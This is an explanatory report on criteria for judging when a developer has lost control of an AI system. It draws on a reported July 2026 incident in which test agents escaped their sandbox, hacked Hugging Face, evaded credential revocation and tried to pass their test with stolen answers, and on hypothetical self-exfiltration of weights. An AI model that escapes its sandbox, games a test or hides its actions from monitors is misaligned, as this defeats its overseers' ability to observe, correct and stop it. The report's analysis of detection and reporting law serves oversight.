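# When an AI system has left its developer's control: criteria and detection

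## What it means for a developer to control an AI system

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated computers, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models exploited unknown software flaws, shared what they found and continued for days before the company began to stop them. The incident gave practical importance to a mostly theoretical question: when has an AI system left its developer's control, and what would someone have to observe to say so?

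The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting the system when it acts in unwanted ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on observation, defining control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed. Under either definition, a developer must be able to observe the system and intervene in its behaviour. Whether the developer can do so depends first of all on where the model is running.

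### Weights, and whose computers they run on

A modern AI model is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model produces useful output, and developing a leading model this way costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Running the trained model, which engineers call "inference", means loading the weights onto suitable chips, giving the model an input and computing an output. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can do this without the developer, though for the largest models the hardware is a real obstacle. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that serving or retraining such models takes substantial computing power and expertise.

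An AI system's weights are data, so they are easy to duplicate, and a developer with many customers runs many copies at once. "The system" may therefore mean many copies in different places, and a developer who controls one copy does not necessarily control the others.

In an API (application programming interface) deployment, the developer runs the model on computers it controls, and customers send requests and receive answers over the internet without ever holding the weights. In a customer-hosted deployment, the weights run on the customer's computers, or on a cloud provider's, under a contract with the developer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Bengio and colleagues give a finer scale of seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code are all freely available. Customer hosting has no separate level on that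 scale, which ranks models by what users may do with them. Whose computers hold the weights matters more for control.

### Agents and sandboxes

A model on its own only turns inputs into outputs. An agent is a model connected to tools and software so that it can act over many steps without a person approving each one. It might run code, browse the web or hand part of the job to another agent. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI, divides a simple agent into five parts: the model with its weights, a fixed text that frames the task, code that passes the model's requests to the right tool, code that extracts the answer from the model's output, and a grader that scores the answer. Engineers call the fixed software around the weights the scaffold or harness.

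A developer can greatly change what an agent does by adjusting its harness and instructions, without touching the weights. After the July breakout, OpenAI measured a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of hacking test, and found that the harness and instructions from its public ChatGPT product could reduce that tendency more than a hundredfold.

Developers often test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a model or agent from reaching anything outside it. OpenAI's sandboxes are virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions, such as editing a file. They limit what code the model can run and, for some tasks, cut off the internet. The model's weights can be on different machines from the sandbox, so an agent can get out of its sandbox while the weights stay where they are. "The model escaped" could mean that an agent left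 its sandbox or that the model itself was copied, and the two call for very different responses.

Sandboxes are also designed with some openings. OpenAI's sandbox allowed a connection to an internal service for installing software, and the agents got out through it. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) reports that Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, believes such a connection meant the environment was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants, where Khlaaf used to audit systems, often physically disconnect their systems from the internet.

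### Five powers of control

A developer controls an AI system to the extent that it can locate, observe, restrict, change and stop every running copy. These five abilities are easier to assess separately because "control" as a whole is too broad to test against evidence.

Locating a system means knowing where each copy runs and on whose authority. A developer that serves a model from its own data centres can look up which servers have loaded which version. Agents are harder to track because software may create, clone and delete them during a single job. Casper and colleagues therefore want agents to carry unique, verifiable identifiers, so that an investigator can determine which agent did what, and on whose behalf.

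To observe an AI system is to see what a copy of it is doing early enough for the knowledge to be useful. The simplest way is to log an agent's actions. OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and flag worrying passages. Those monitors did not run on the July tests. OpenAI has since concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It is reasonable to say that the company had the power to observe the agents but was not using it. That failing is quicker to fix than having no monitor at all.

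Restricting a system means reducing what a running copy can reach or do. A common way to do this is to revoke an access key. The program keeps running but can no longer use the key. This works even when nobody knows where the program is, but it may not work for long. By July 8, OpenAI had rebuilt the software service its agents had been abusing and had revoked their credentials, but that same day the agents got back onto the internet by another route through the same service.

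Changing a system means altering its weights or its harness, for instance by retraining the model or replacing a faulty version with a corrected one. In an API deployment, the developer can do this for every customer at once because it decides which version handles each request. Tse and colleagues point out that once other people have the weights, a fix reaches only those who choose to install it.

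Stopping a system means ending every running copy and keeping it from starting again. OpenAI first halted the test runs. In an update to its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) added that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. Encryption helps prevent a restart because the weights cannot be loaded until they are decrypted. For cases where an ordinary shutdown fails, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists some alternatives: terminating the system at the infrastructure level, isolating it from the network, and revoking its credentials. Of these, only termination stops the system, since a program without a network or credentials may keep computing. Stopping an agent also does not undo what it has already done, so Casper and colleagues want operators to be able to reverse an agent's actions as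 well as halt them.

These powers depend on one another. A developer that can shut down every copy it knows about can fully stop the system only if it knows about every copy, so a failure to locate copies can become a failure to stop them without anyone noticing. Official wording does not always reflect this. The European Union's code of practice, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", with no mention of finding or watching it.

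A developer can also know who has its models without being able to observe, change or stop them. Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told a US appeals court in April 2026 that it had no visibility into its technology and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed it. Newsday reported from the same filing that Anthropic also said it could not manipulate Claude on classified military networks. Anthropic was fighting the government's attempt to label it a supply chain risk, so it had a reason to describe its control as weak, and the filing is better evidence of its legal position than of what it could technically do.

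### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about whether a company has "lost control" of an AI system often switch between three questions: whether the system does what its developer wants, whether the developer could stop it, and whether anyone could.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control from alignment, which is whether a system does what its developer wants. It argues that a system pursuing the wrong objectives may still be under control if the safety measures around it are good enough, though it adds that researchers dispute whether any measures would be good enough for a highly capable system. It also argues that a perfectly aligned system will remain controllable. That is plausible if control means being able to predict and steer the system, as it does in the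 paper, but not if control means having the five powers. If the court filing is accurate, Anthropic cannot see the Claude models on the Pentagon's networks or switch them off, even if they behave exactly as it would wish.

The developer could not stop the system, but the Pentagon presumably can. A system may therefore leave its developer's control while remaining firmly under another party's. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control scenario" for much worse cases, in which systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control".

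"Anyone" is also ambiguous. Suppose ten thousand people have downloaded an open-weight model and are running it. Each person controls their own copy because they can stop it, but nobody can stop all the copies, so the model as a whole is under no one's control. Cases like this support the argument by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, that any claim about control should specify who has it and at what level.

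### Control taken, evaded and given up

A developer can lose control of a copy of an AI system in three ways. An intruder or employee may steal the weights. The system may, through its own actions, defeat the measures meant to control it, as happened in July. Or the developer may give up control, wholly by publishing the weights or partly by giving them to a customer. These cases can overlap, since an employee might tell an agent to smuggle the weights out.

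Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but developers routinely publish weights. Tse and colleagues call such releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public.

The same weights on the same hardware work the same way whether a thief, the model or the developer put them there, so the machine running a copy may not show how the copy got there. That history still matters for blame and repair, and it affects what people are willing to call loss of control. Tse and colleagues describe how open release removes the developer's ability to restrict access, monitor use and roll back a release, but they leave loss of control off their list of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. These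 positions are compatible if "loss of control" covers only losses that the AI system itself causes, which seems to be what they mean.

Four conditions are candidates for an observable sign that control has gone:

- Weight exfiltration is the copying of weights to a place the developer did not authorise, by a person or by the model.
- Self-provisioned compute is computing power that a system obtained for itself without authorisation, for instance on a server it broke into.
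- A persistent agent keeps acting after its task, its authorisation or its responsible person is gone.
- Open-weight release makes the weights available to everyone with the developer's consent.

None of them obviously removes all five powers. An agent that has hijacked an outside server may still depend on the developer's machines for every step of its reasoning. If so, the developer can stop it by not running the next step.

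### Why anyone wants a yes or a no

Chin and colleagues argue that control is not binary, which is consistent with a developer holding the five powers to varying degrees over many copies. But the decisions that depend on whether a developer has control are binary, such as whether a company files a report with a regulator, whether a government starts an emergency response, and whether anyone searches for copies when weights may have got out.

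In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and they urged governments to establish a shared definition and criteria for detection. A year later, according to Booth, observers called the breakout at OpenAI the first real-world loss-of-control scenario, while OpenAI called it a warning shot about the "possibility of loss-of-control incidents". The label mattered in practice because, as Booth also reported, no law compelled the company to disclose the breakout.

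OpenAI has since adopted an internal rule of a kind that is missing outside the company. When one of the most severe alerts comes in, the people on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They are expected to pause if in doubt, even though the evidence may still be poor. A rule for declaring a public emergency could hardly work this way, because a mistaken declaration does far more harm than a mistaken pause, which loses some computing time. Evidence that justifies a pause by the engineer on call might not yet justify a government in declaring an emergency.

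## How researchers and other industries define loss of control

Suppose an agent copies its own weights to a server it has no permission to use, and starts running there. The copy does no damage, and after a week an engineer notices it and deletes it in an afternoon. Whether the developer lost control during that week depends on the definition. The table applies five definitions to this case, including one from Apollo Research, in which Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) sort events by how much damage they do and how hard the damage is to halt.

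| Definition | What counts as loss of control | The copy that ran for a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | No |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Advanced systems operate outside human control, with no clear path back | No, at least once someone had found it |
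| Somani and colleagues (RAND) | Human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results | Doubtful: oversight failed, but nothing came of it |
| Uuk and colleagues | The developer can no longer reliably predict or steer the system | Yes |
| Stix and colleagues (Apollo Research) | Damage above roughly $1.4 billion that is hard or impossible to contain | No, only a "deviation" |

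Much of the disagreement is about recovery. Stix and colleagues pointed out that the phrase "no clear path to regaining control" leaves it unclear whether a case counts if recovery is possible but very hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in its chapter on loss of control, counts cases where recovery would be extremely costly. Neither wording helps much during the week when nobody knew about the copy, because nobody could have said whether removing it would take an afternoon or prove impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, classifies incidents by whether recovery is extremely costly or impossible. That is a reasonable basis for planning, but on the first day of an incident a responder will often not know which kind it is.

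The definitions also differ over whose control matters. A system can leave its developer's control and stay under someone else's, as with the Pentagon's copies of Claude, so the international report's definition is too narrow for deciding whether the developer has lost control. The definition that Uuk and colleagues use refers to the developer but is very broad. They accept that an AI system could meet it just by being unpredictable. Since no developer can fully predict what a model will do, the definition, read literally, would mean that developers lack control of most models from the start.

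Somani and colleagues' definition refers to oversight where the others refer to control. Oversight can fail while people can still stop a system, as happened in July, when OpenAI was not running its monitors. Definitions also differ on how control is lost. The chapter in the international report covers only "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. The Singapore Consensus also includes people passively ceding control, and the possibility that loss of control could result from a deliberate human decision to release a highly agentic system.

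The last difference is whether loss of control requires harm. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's policy on catastrophic risk, defines it as people losing, with no feasible way to regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down a system with the potential for significant real-world impact. Meta reasons that nobody can list in advance all the harms an uncontrolled system might do, but the company can test the means of control that exist today. It currently tracks its ability to evaluate a model before deployment and to monitor it in operation. Meta's definition is close to the five powers of control, and it allows someone to notice a loss of control before anything terrible has happened.

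### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues took the opposite approach and started from harm. They searched 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies for passages explaining in some detail how an AI system might cause a particular outcome. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, of which 12 were concrete enough to estimate the cost of the outcome. For half of these they found existing cost estimates for the same or a very similar disaster, and for the rest they made rough calculations. Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction. Two involve engineered pandemics, two involve failures of critical infrastructure, and the others are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of human manipulation.

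They plotted the 12 on a graph. One axis is severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly. The other is persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping the AI system and also stopping whatever it has set off, such as an epidemic. Both axes run from 0 to 100, and the score depends on the estimated cost:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

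An event costing one dollar scores 0, and an event costing $550 trillion, the highest estimate in the set, scores 100.

The graph has three regions: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. A deviation causes less than about $1.4 billion in damage (a score of 62) and is easy to contain. The team's examples are a coding agent that wiped a production database after a user had told it to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control causes great damage that people can eventually contain, perhaps at great expense, and includes eight of the 12 scenarios. Strict loss of control is total and permanent, and includes the four extinction scenarios. Stix and colleagues set the $1.4 billion threshold by adjusting a figure for inflation from a 2011 US government assessment of national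 risks, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion.

They concluded that deviations are not loss of control, because none of the concrete scenarios in the literature falls below the line. This is weak evidence, because they had chosen works on the implications of future AI progress, and people who write scenarios for such works are usually interested in catastrophes. The least costly of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion. A wiped database would be unlikely to appear among them even if it properly counted as loss of control.

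The graph also contains less information than it seems to. Published work rarely includes much detail about persistence, so the team used the same cost estimate for both axes, which puts all 12 scenarios on a diagonal line. The graph therefore cannot show a scenario that does little damage but can't be stopped, such as a harmless program that nobody can delete, even though "loss of control" seems a very natural description of it.

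Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the axes are arbitrary, the boundaries are inexact, and economic impact may not be the best proxy. They suggest that effects on health or wellbeing might work better, though adapting those measures would take much more research. They also suspect that extinction is overrepresented because it is so easy to price. The choice of threshold is debatable too. The same government assessment used $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so they could have cited it just as well for a threshold ten times lower.

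An observer usually could not place an event in one of these degrees while it was happening. Suppose an AI system breaks into a power company's network but has not yet touched anything. This counts as a deviation. If the system then causes a regional blackout, the event may count as bounded loss of control, even though the developer's ability to stop the system might not have changed. Persistence is even harder to judge, because it depends on how well attempts to stop the system will go, and nobody has made them yet. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" in which it may be difficult to pinpoint when control was lost. Their degrees are useful for comparing incidents afterwards and for deciding which kinds to prepare for, but not much use to someone responding to an incident in progress.

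*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, quotes a more practical definition by the Institute for Security and Technology. Under that definition, an operator has lost control when a system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent or constrain unwanted outcomes, or "revert the system to a previous safe state". An operator can test the last condition by trying to restore a safe state. Engineers have similar tests for other automated systems.

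### Control as a loop

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, sets out two conditions for controllability. The system must be able to show its state to a controller, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. The controller, an authorised person or other external agent, acts through "control points", such as a physical switch or a function that receives a signal. Handing over control means handing over these points.

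TS 8200 also defines an "out of control state" as an unsafe state in which the system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". Possible causes include interrupted communication, limited resources and "system defection", but the definition applies regardless of the cause.

A note in the TS 8200 specification classes uncertain states as unsafe. If a developer cannot tell what an agent is doing and cannot get an instruction through to it, the agent is out of control, even if it is idle. A cut cable could be enough to put an agent in this state. This rule seems too strict for declaring a public emergency, but it is sensible for deciding when to investigate, because it requires the developer to show that the agent is safe.

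TS 8200 is less helpful when a system can be copied. If someone copies a model's weights, the original still follows instructions and passes every test of controllability, while the copy follows the instructions of whoever holds its new control points. Applying the specification to either copy gives a clear result, but a developer can only test the copies it knows about.

Safety engineers have another approach, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), and an associated method of analysis, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* explains that STAMP models control as a loop. A controller sends commands to a process, sensors send back information on the process, and the controller uses that information to update its model of the process and choose the next command. Control is lost when the process goes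 outside its safety limits. STPA looks for four kinds of mistake, all of which can happen without a broken part or a hostile AI system: the controller fails to give a necessary command, gives an unnecessary one, gives one at the wrong time, or keeps one in force for the wrong length of time.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies STPA to a coding agent inside an AI company. One hazard it identifies is that a command to kill the agent arrives too late because the warning signal was delayed or lost, or the company's decision procedure was slow. It notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both described reviewing agents' sessions after they end, and it mentions a monitoring delay of 30 minutes.

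In a hypothetical example, an agent starts work at 10:00. At 10:05, while trying to fix a failing test, it edits a file that determines which servers it can reach. It finishes at 10:40. The monitor reads the log and raises an alert at 11:10, and a security officer spends ten minutes getting approval before ordering a stop at 11:20. The session has already ended, but the edited file is still there for the next agent to use. If the agent took one action every five seconds, it took 420 actions between editing the file and finishing, all before the monitor started reading the log.

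Everything in this example worked as designed. The agent was never out of control in the sense of TS 8200, because it would have stopped on command at any moment. The feedback path failed. The paper's definition of loss of control in internal deployment covers such cases, because it requires that people be able to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

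It would be worse if the log never reached the monitor, because the security officer would see no alerts, just as when nothing is wrong. One remedy is to make the agent's computer send a signal every minute and treat a missing signal as an alarm. But some feedback paths decay too slowly to trigger such an alarm. The same paper describes how staff might remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything and let exceptions to permissions pile up. Each change may be reasonable by itself, and there may be no single moment when control was lost.

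### Drones and radioactive sources

Stix and colleagues also found that other industries use "loss of control" to mean everything from a car swerving off its intended path to unauthorised access to personal data, and they concluded that such definitions were of limited use for AI. That may be right, but some industries also have rules about what people must do when they lose control, or might lose it, and these rules are more instructive than the definitions.

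The pilot of a small drone controls it from the ground through what the US National Academies call a command and control link. Control is lost when the pilot can no longer command the aircraft, which can be established without judging the drone's intent. The US federal rule *§ 107.19 Remote pilot in command* requires the pilot to ensure that the drone will pose no undue hazard if control is lost "for any reason", so the pilot has to plan for that loss.

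Aviation has a clear test for whether control has been lost, but pilots of small drones only have to report operations that involve harm. Under *§ 107.9 Safety event reporting*, a pilot has ten days to report an operation that involved a serious injury, a loss of consciousness or certain kinds of property damage. A pilot whose drone stops responding and comes down harmlessly in a field does not have to report it under this rule.

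In the nuclear industry, as Stix and colleagues note, "loss of control" can mean losing a licensed radioactive source. The US rule they cite covers losses that threaten to expose someone to a dangerous dose as well as losses that already have, so the holder may have to report a missing source before anyone is hurt. Control here means custody, which the holder loses when they no longer know where the source is.

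Both ideas apply to AI. Without waiting for damage, a developer can check whether a system still responds to commands, as a drone pilot would, and whether all copies of it are accounted for, as the holder of a radioactive source would check on the source.

The physical facts about drones and radioactive sources apply less well to AI. A drone has one body and a limited supply of power, so a runaway drone soon comes down. A radioactive source can only be in one place, so an inventory can show that it is missing, and recovering it ends the emergency. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing, and finding one stolen copy does not show that there are no others. A rule based on custody is still a good rule for AI, but developers would have to detect the copying, and they could rarely be sure that they had recovered every copy.

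### What a usable criterion has to do

A usable criterion has to be observable, so that two people with the same logs usually reach the same answer. "No clear path to regaining control" is hard to apply consistently because people can disagree about what is clear. It is much easier to settle whether an agent carried out a stop command, provided that someone other than the agent records the result.

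It also has to be timely, so that people can apply it while they can still act. Apollo's cost thresholds don't meet this requirement. The car industry includes timeliness in its definition of controllability. According to Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, the safety standard ISO 26262 defines controllability as the ability to avoid a specified harm "through the timely reactions of the driver", with four classes ranging from generally controllable to difficult or uncontrollable. They point out that this definition assumes an attentive driver and so cannot apply directly to highly automated vehicles. An agent that works overnight poses the same problem, because it may be easy to stop, but only if someone is watching.

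A criterion must be hard for both the developer and the AI system to game. A developer that has to report only what it notices has a reason to notice less, so a criterion should treat missing logs as a bad sign. Meta's warning signs include a model's ability to work out when someone is monitoring it and to behave well only then. An agent might obey every stop command in a drill while another copy of it ran elsewhere. Records that the agent cannot edit, such as a cloud provider's logs, are better evidence than the agent's account of what it did.

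Finally, people must be able to apply the criterion without knowing the system's motives. Uuk and colleagues limit their assessment of the evidence to power-seeking AI systems and to losses of control that no human intended. That is a reasonable limit for research, but an engineer may not know during an incident whether an agent is seeking power, misreading its instructions or following an employee's secret instructions. The agent could leave the same traces on the server in all three cases, and the engineer would still have to find the copy and shut it down.

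## What the law counts as loss of control

California's SB 53, the first US law on the most capable AI models, requires developers to report loss of control to the state only if it causes death or bodily injury. Under this law, the developer of the agent described earlier, which copied its own weights to an outside server and ran there unnoticed for a week, would probably not have to tell anyone.

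### California's four reportable events

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, uses the term "critical safety incident" for any of four events:

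- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

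SB 53 does not define loss of control, but its loss-of-control clause applies only when there is death or bodily injury. This makes a definition less urgent, because a developer whose runaway agent has hurt someone will find it hard to argue that nothing reportable happened. Still, if a patient is hurt after following a chatbot's dangerous medical advice, the developer could say that the model was wrong but never out of control. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) makes the clause look broader than it is by adding loss of property, which the enacted clause does not mention.

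Because of the injury requirement, a theft of model weights can become reportable months after it happens. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights in March, then uses the model in October to attack a hospital, and a patient dies. The developer had nothing to report in March. The theft becomes a critical safety incident in October, but the developer has to report it only once it discovers the incident, and it cannot see what the stolen copy is doing. It might read about the attack in the news without ever learning that its model was involved.

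Only the deception clause applies when nobody has suffered harm, and all its conditions must hold. The model must deceive its developer, so deceiving a customer's monitoring system does not count. The deception must be aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring, happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and happen in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the agent in the example had disguised the transfer of its weights as a routine backup, it would have met every condition except possibly the last. Whether it met the last would depend on what the model could do in a week outside its developer's control, and people could easily disagree about that.

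A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The report need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The law therefore covers models that a company uses only internally. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised annual summary.

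### Evading control as a route to catastrophe

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also refers to control. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

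This definition treats evading control as one way a catastrophe can come about, so evasion has no legal significance under it without the prospect of mass harm. The model itself must also do the evading. If a thief copies the weights and the model follows the thief's orders, the developer has lost control, but the model has not clearly evaded anyone.

The words "developer or user" don't settle whether an AI system must evade the control of both. Read literally, evading either one is enough, so an agent that follows a customer's instruction to ignore its developer's restrictions would qualify, even though the customer still controls it. But SB 53 excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. If Anthropic cannot observe or stop the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's networks, that alone creates no catastrophic risk under the law as long as the Pentagon uses them lawfully.

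This definition affects planning more than reporting, since a large developer must consider loss of control in advance even if it never has to report an incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which has to cover the danger of a model getting around oversight during internal use. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use, by default every three months.

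### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). Both states have enacted their laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), but New York's does not take effect until January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

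New York's deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days. Gluck reports that a developer has 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second starting point matters more than the number of hours. If a developer finds strong evidence of an incident on Monday and its investigators confirm it on Friday, New York's 72 hours could start on Monday. In California, the developer can argue that it discovered the incident on Friday and so has 15 days from then.

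### How the injury requirement got in

In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to report some incidents even if no one was hurt. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the June 2024 version. Its reportable incidents included theft or "escape of the model weights", a model autonomously doing something other than what a user had requested, and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Each had to demonstrably increase the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. Developers would have had 72 hours to report.

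SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, also covered shutdown. Before training a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the model and all the copies and derivatives the developer controlled. The committee pointed out that this duty covered only models that developers controlled, to reassure people who feared that open models would come with a built-in kill switch. The limit is sensible, because nobody can promise to shut down a copy on a stranger's computer. But the duty would not have covered an escaped copy, and the main thing left for the developer to do would have been to report the escape.

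New York's first RAISE bill had almost the same list. The text published by the New York State Senate covered theft and escape of weights, unrequested autonomous behaviour and failed controls, provided that the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The list was still in the bill when the legislature passed it in June 2025, according to the National Law Review. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December with amendments that aligned it with California's law.

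SB 53 itself was broader until its last few weeks. The version described in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an Assembly committee analysis from July of that year, counted any unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not it led to harm. Loss of control counted if it caused financial loss or property damage, and the deception clause had no condition about catastrophic risk. The committee also proposed that developers disclose whether they could still shut down a model in a critical incident, but the enacted law does not require this. In September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes that lawmakers had made to meet opponents' concerns, which included limiting some kinds of incident to "those that actually result in harm".

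The narrower wording is defensible. Agents often do things that nobody asked for, such as deleting the wrong file, and a state office would learn little from most reports of them. The earlier bills excluded trivial cases by covering only events that increased the risk of a critical harm. Deciding whether an event did so takes judgement, whereas records usually show whether someone was injured.

But a report required only after an injury comes too late to prevent it. Arnold and Llerena argue that if companies report only massive damage or loss of life, the government will learn only what it would have known anyway. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when no harm follows. This seems right for stolen weights. Thefts should be rare enough for officials to read every report, and a warning is most useful in the weeks before a thief uses the weights.

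### Was the July breakout reportable?

OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a hacking test in July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect. Arnold and Llerena applied the law to the incident within days and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. The three clauses that require harm did not apply, because no one was physically hurt and the financial damage was far below $1 billion. Only the deception clause could have required a report.

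They found each of its conditions uncertain. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which might count as deceiving the developer. But the agents might simply have used every available means of solving the task, and the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Exploiting a software flaw is also not obviously deception, because an agent can get past a control without lying to anyone. The agents' use of stolen credentials against Hugging Face looks more like deception, but the clause covers only deception of the model's own developer.

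Commentators disagree about SB 53's exception for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena argue that the exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking within a controlled environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better. If any evaluation qualified for the exception, a developer could avoid reporting a model's deception whenever it happened during a test, which is where developers are most likely to see it. Even on their reading, whether the exception applies depends largely on what the developer designed the test to do, and the best evidence of that is in the developer's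 own files.

Arnold and Llerena thought the condition about catastrophic risk would be the hardest to meet. The breakout showed that the agents could carry out a cyberattack by themselves, but most improvements in AI make its actions more consequential, and the damage was far from mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. This is a fair reading, but SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one of the routes to catastrophe, and the condition requires evidence of increased risk, not large losses. A regulator could reasonably argue that the agents provided that evidence by breaking out of a test and into a company. A developer could just as reasonably reply that breaking into one company shows little about the chance of a catastrophe.

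Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the breakout did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener told Pho's publication, Mission Local, that choosing the narrower law over SB 1047 had been a mistake. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have made a report more likely, since the agents did things nobody had requested and OpenAI's technical controls failed. But OpenAI could still have disputed whether the breakout demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have left OpenAI less room to argue, because it covered loss of control that damaged someone's money or property, and Hugging Face had to deal with a break-in.

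Even a mandatory report might have contained little more than a date and a short description. These would not have answered the questions that Arnold and Llerena say outsiders needed answered, including how secure the sandbox was, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, and how much time and effort it took to regain control. They consider the last question essential to giving "loss of control" a workable meaning. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, likewise concludes that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

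### Proposals to close the gap

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by extending it to models still in training or evaluation and requiring developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI defined such incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information".

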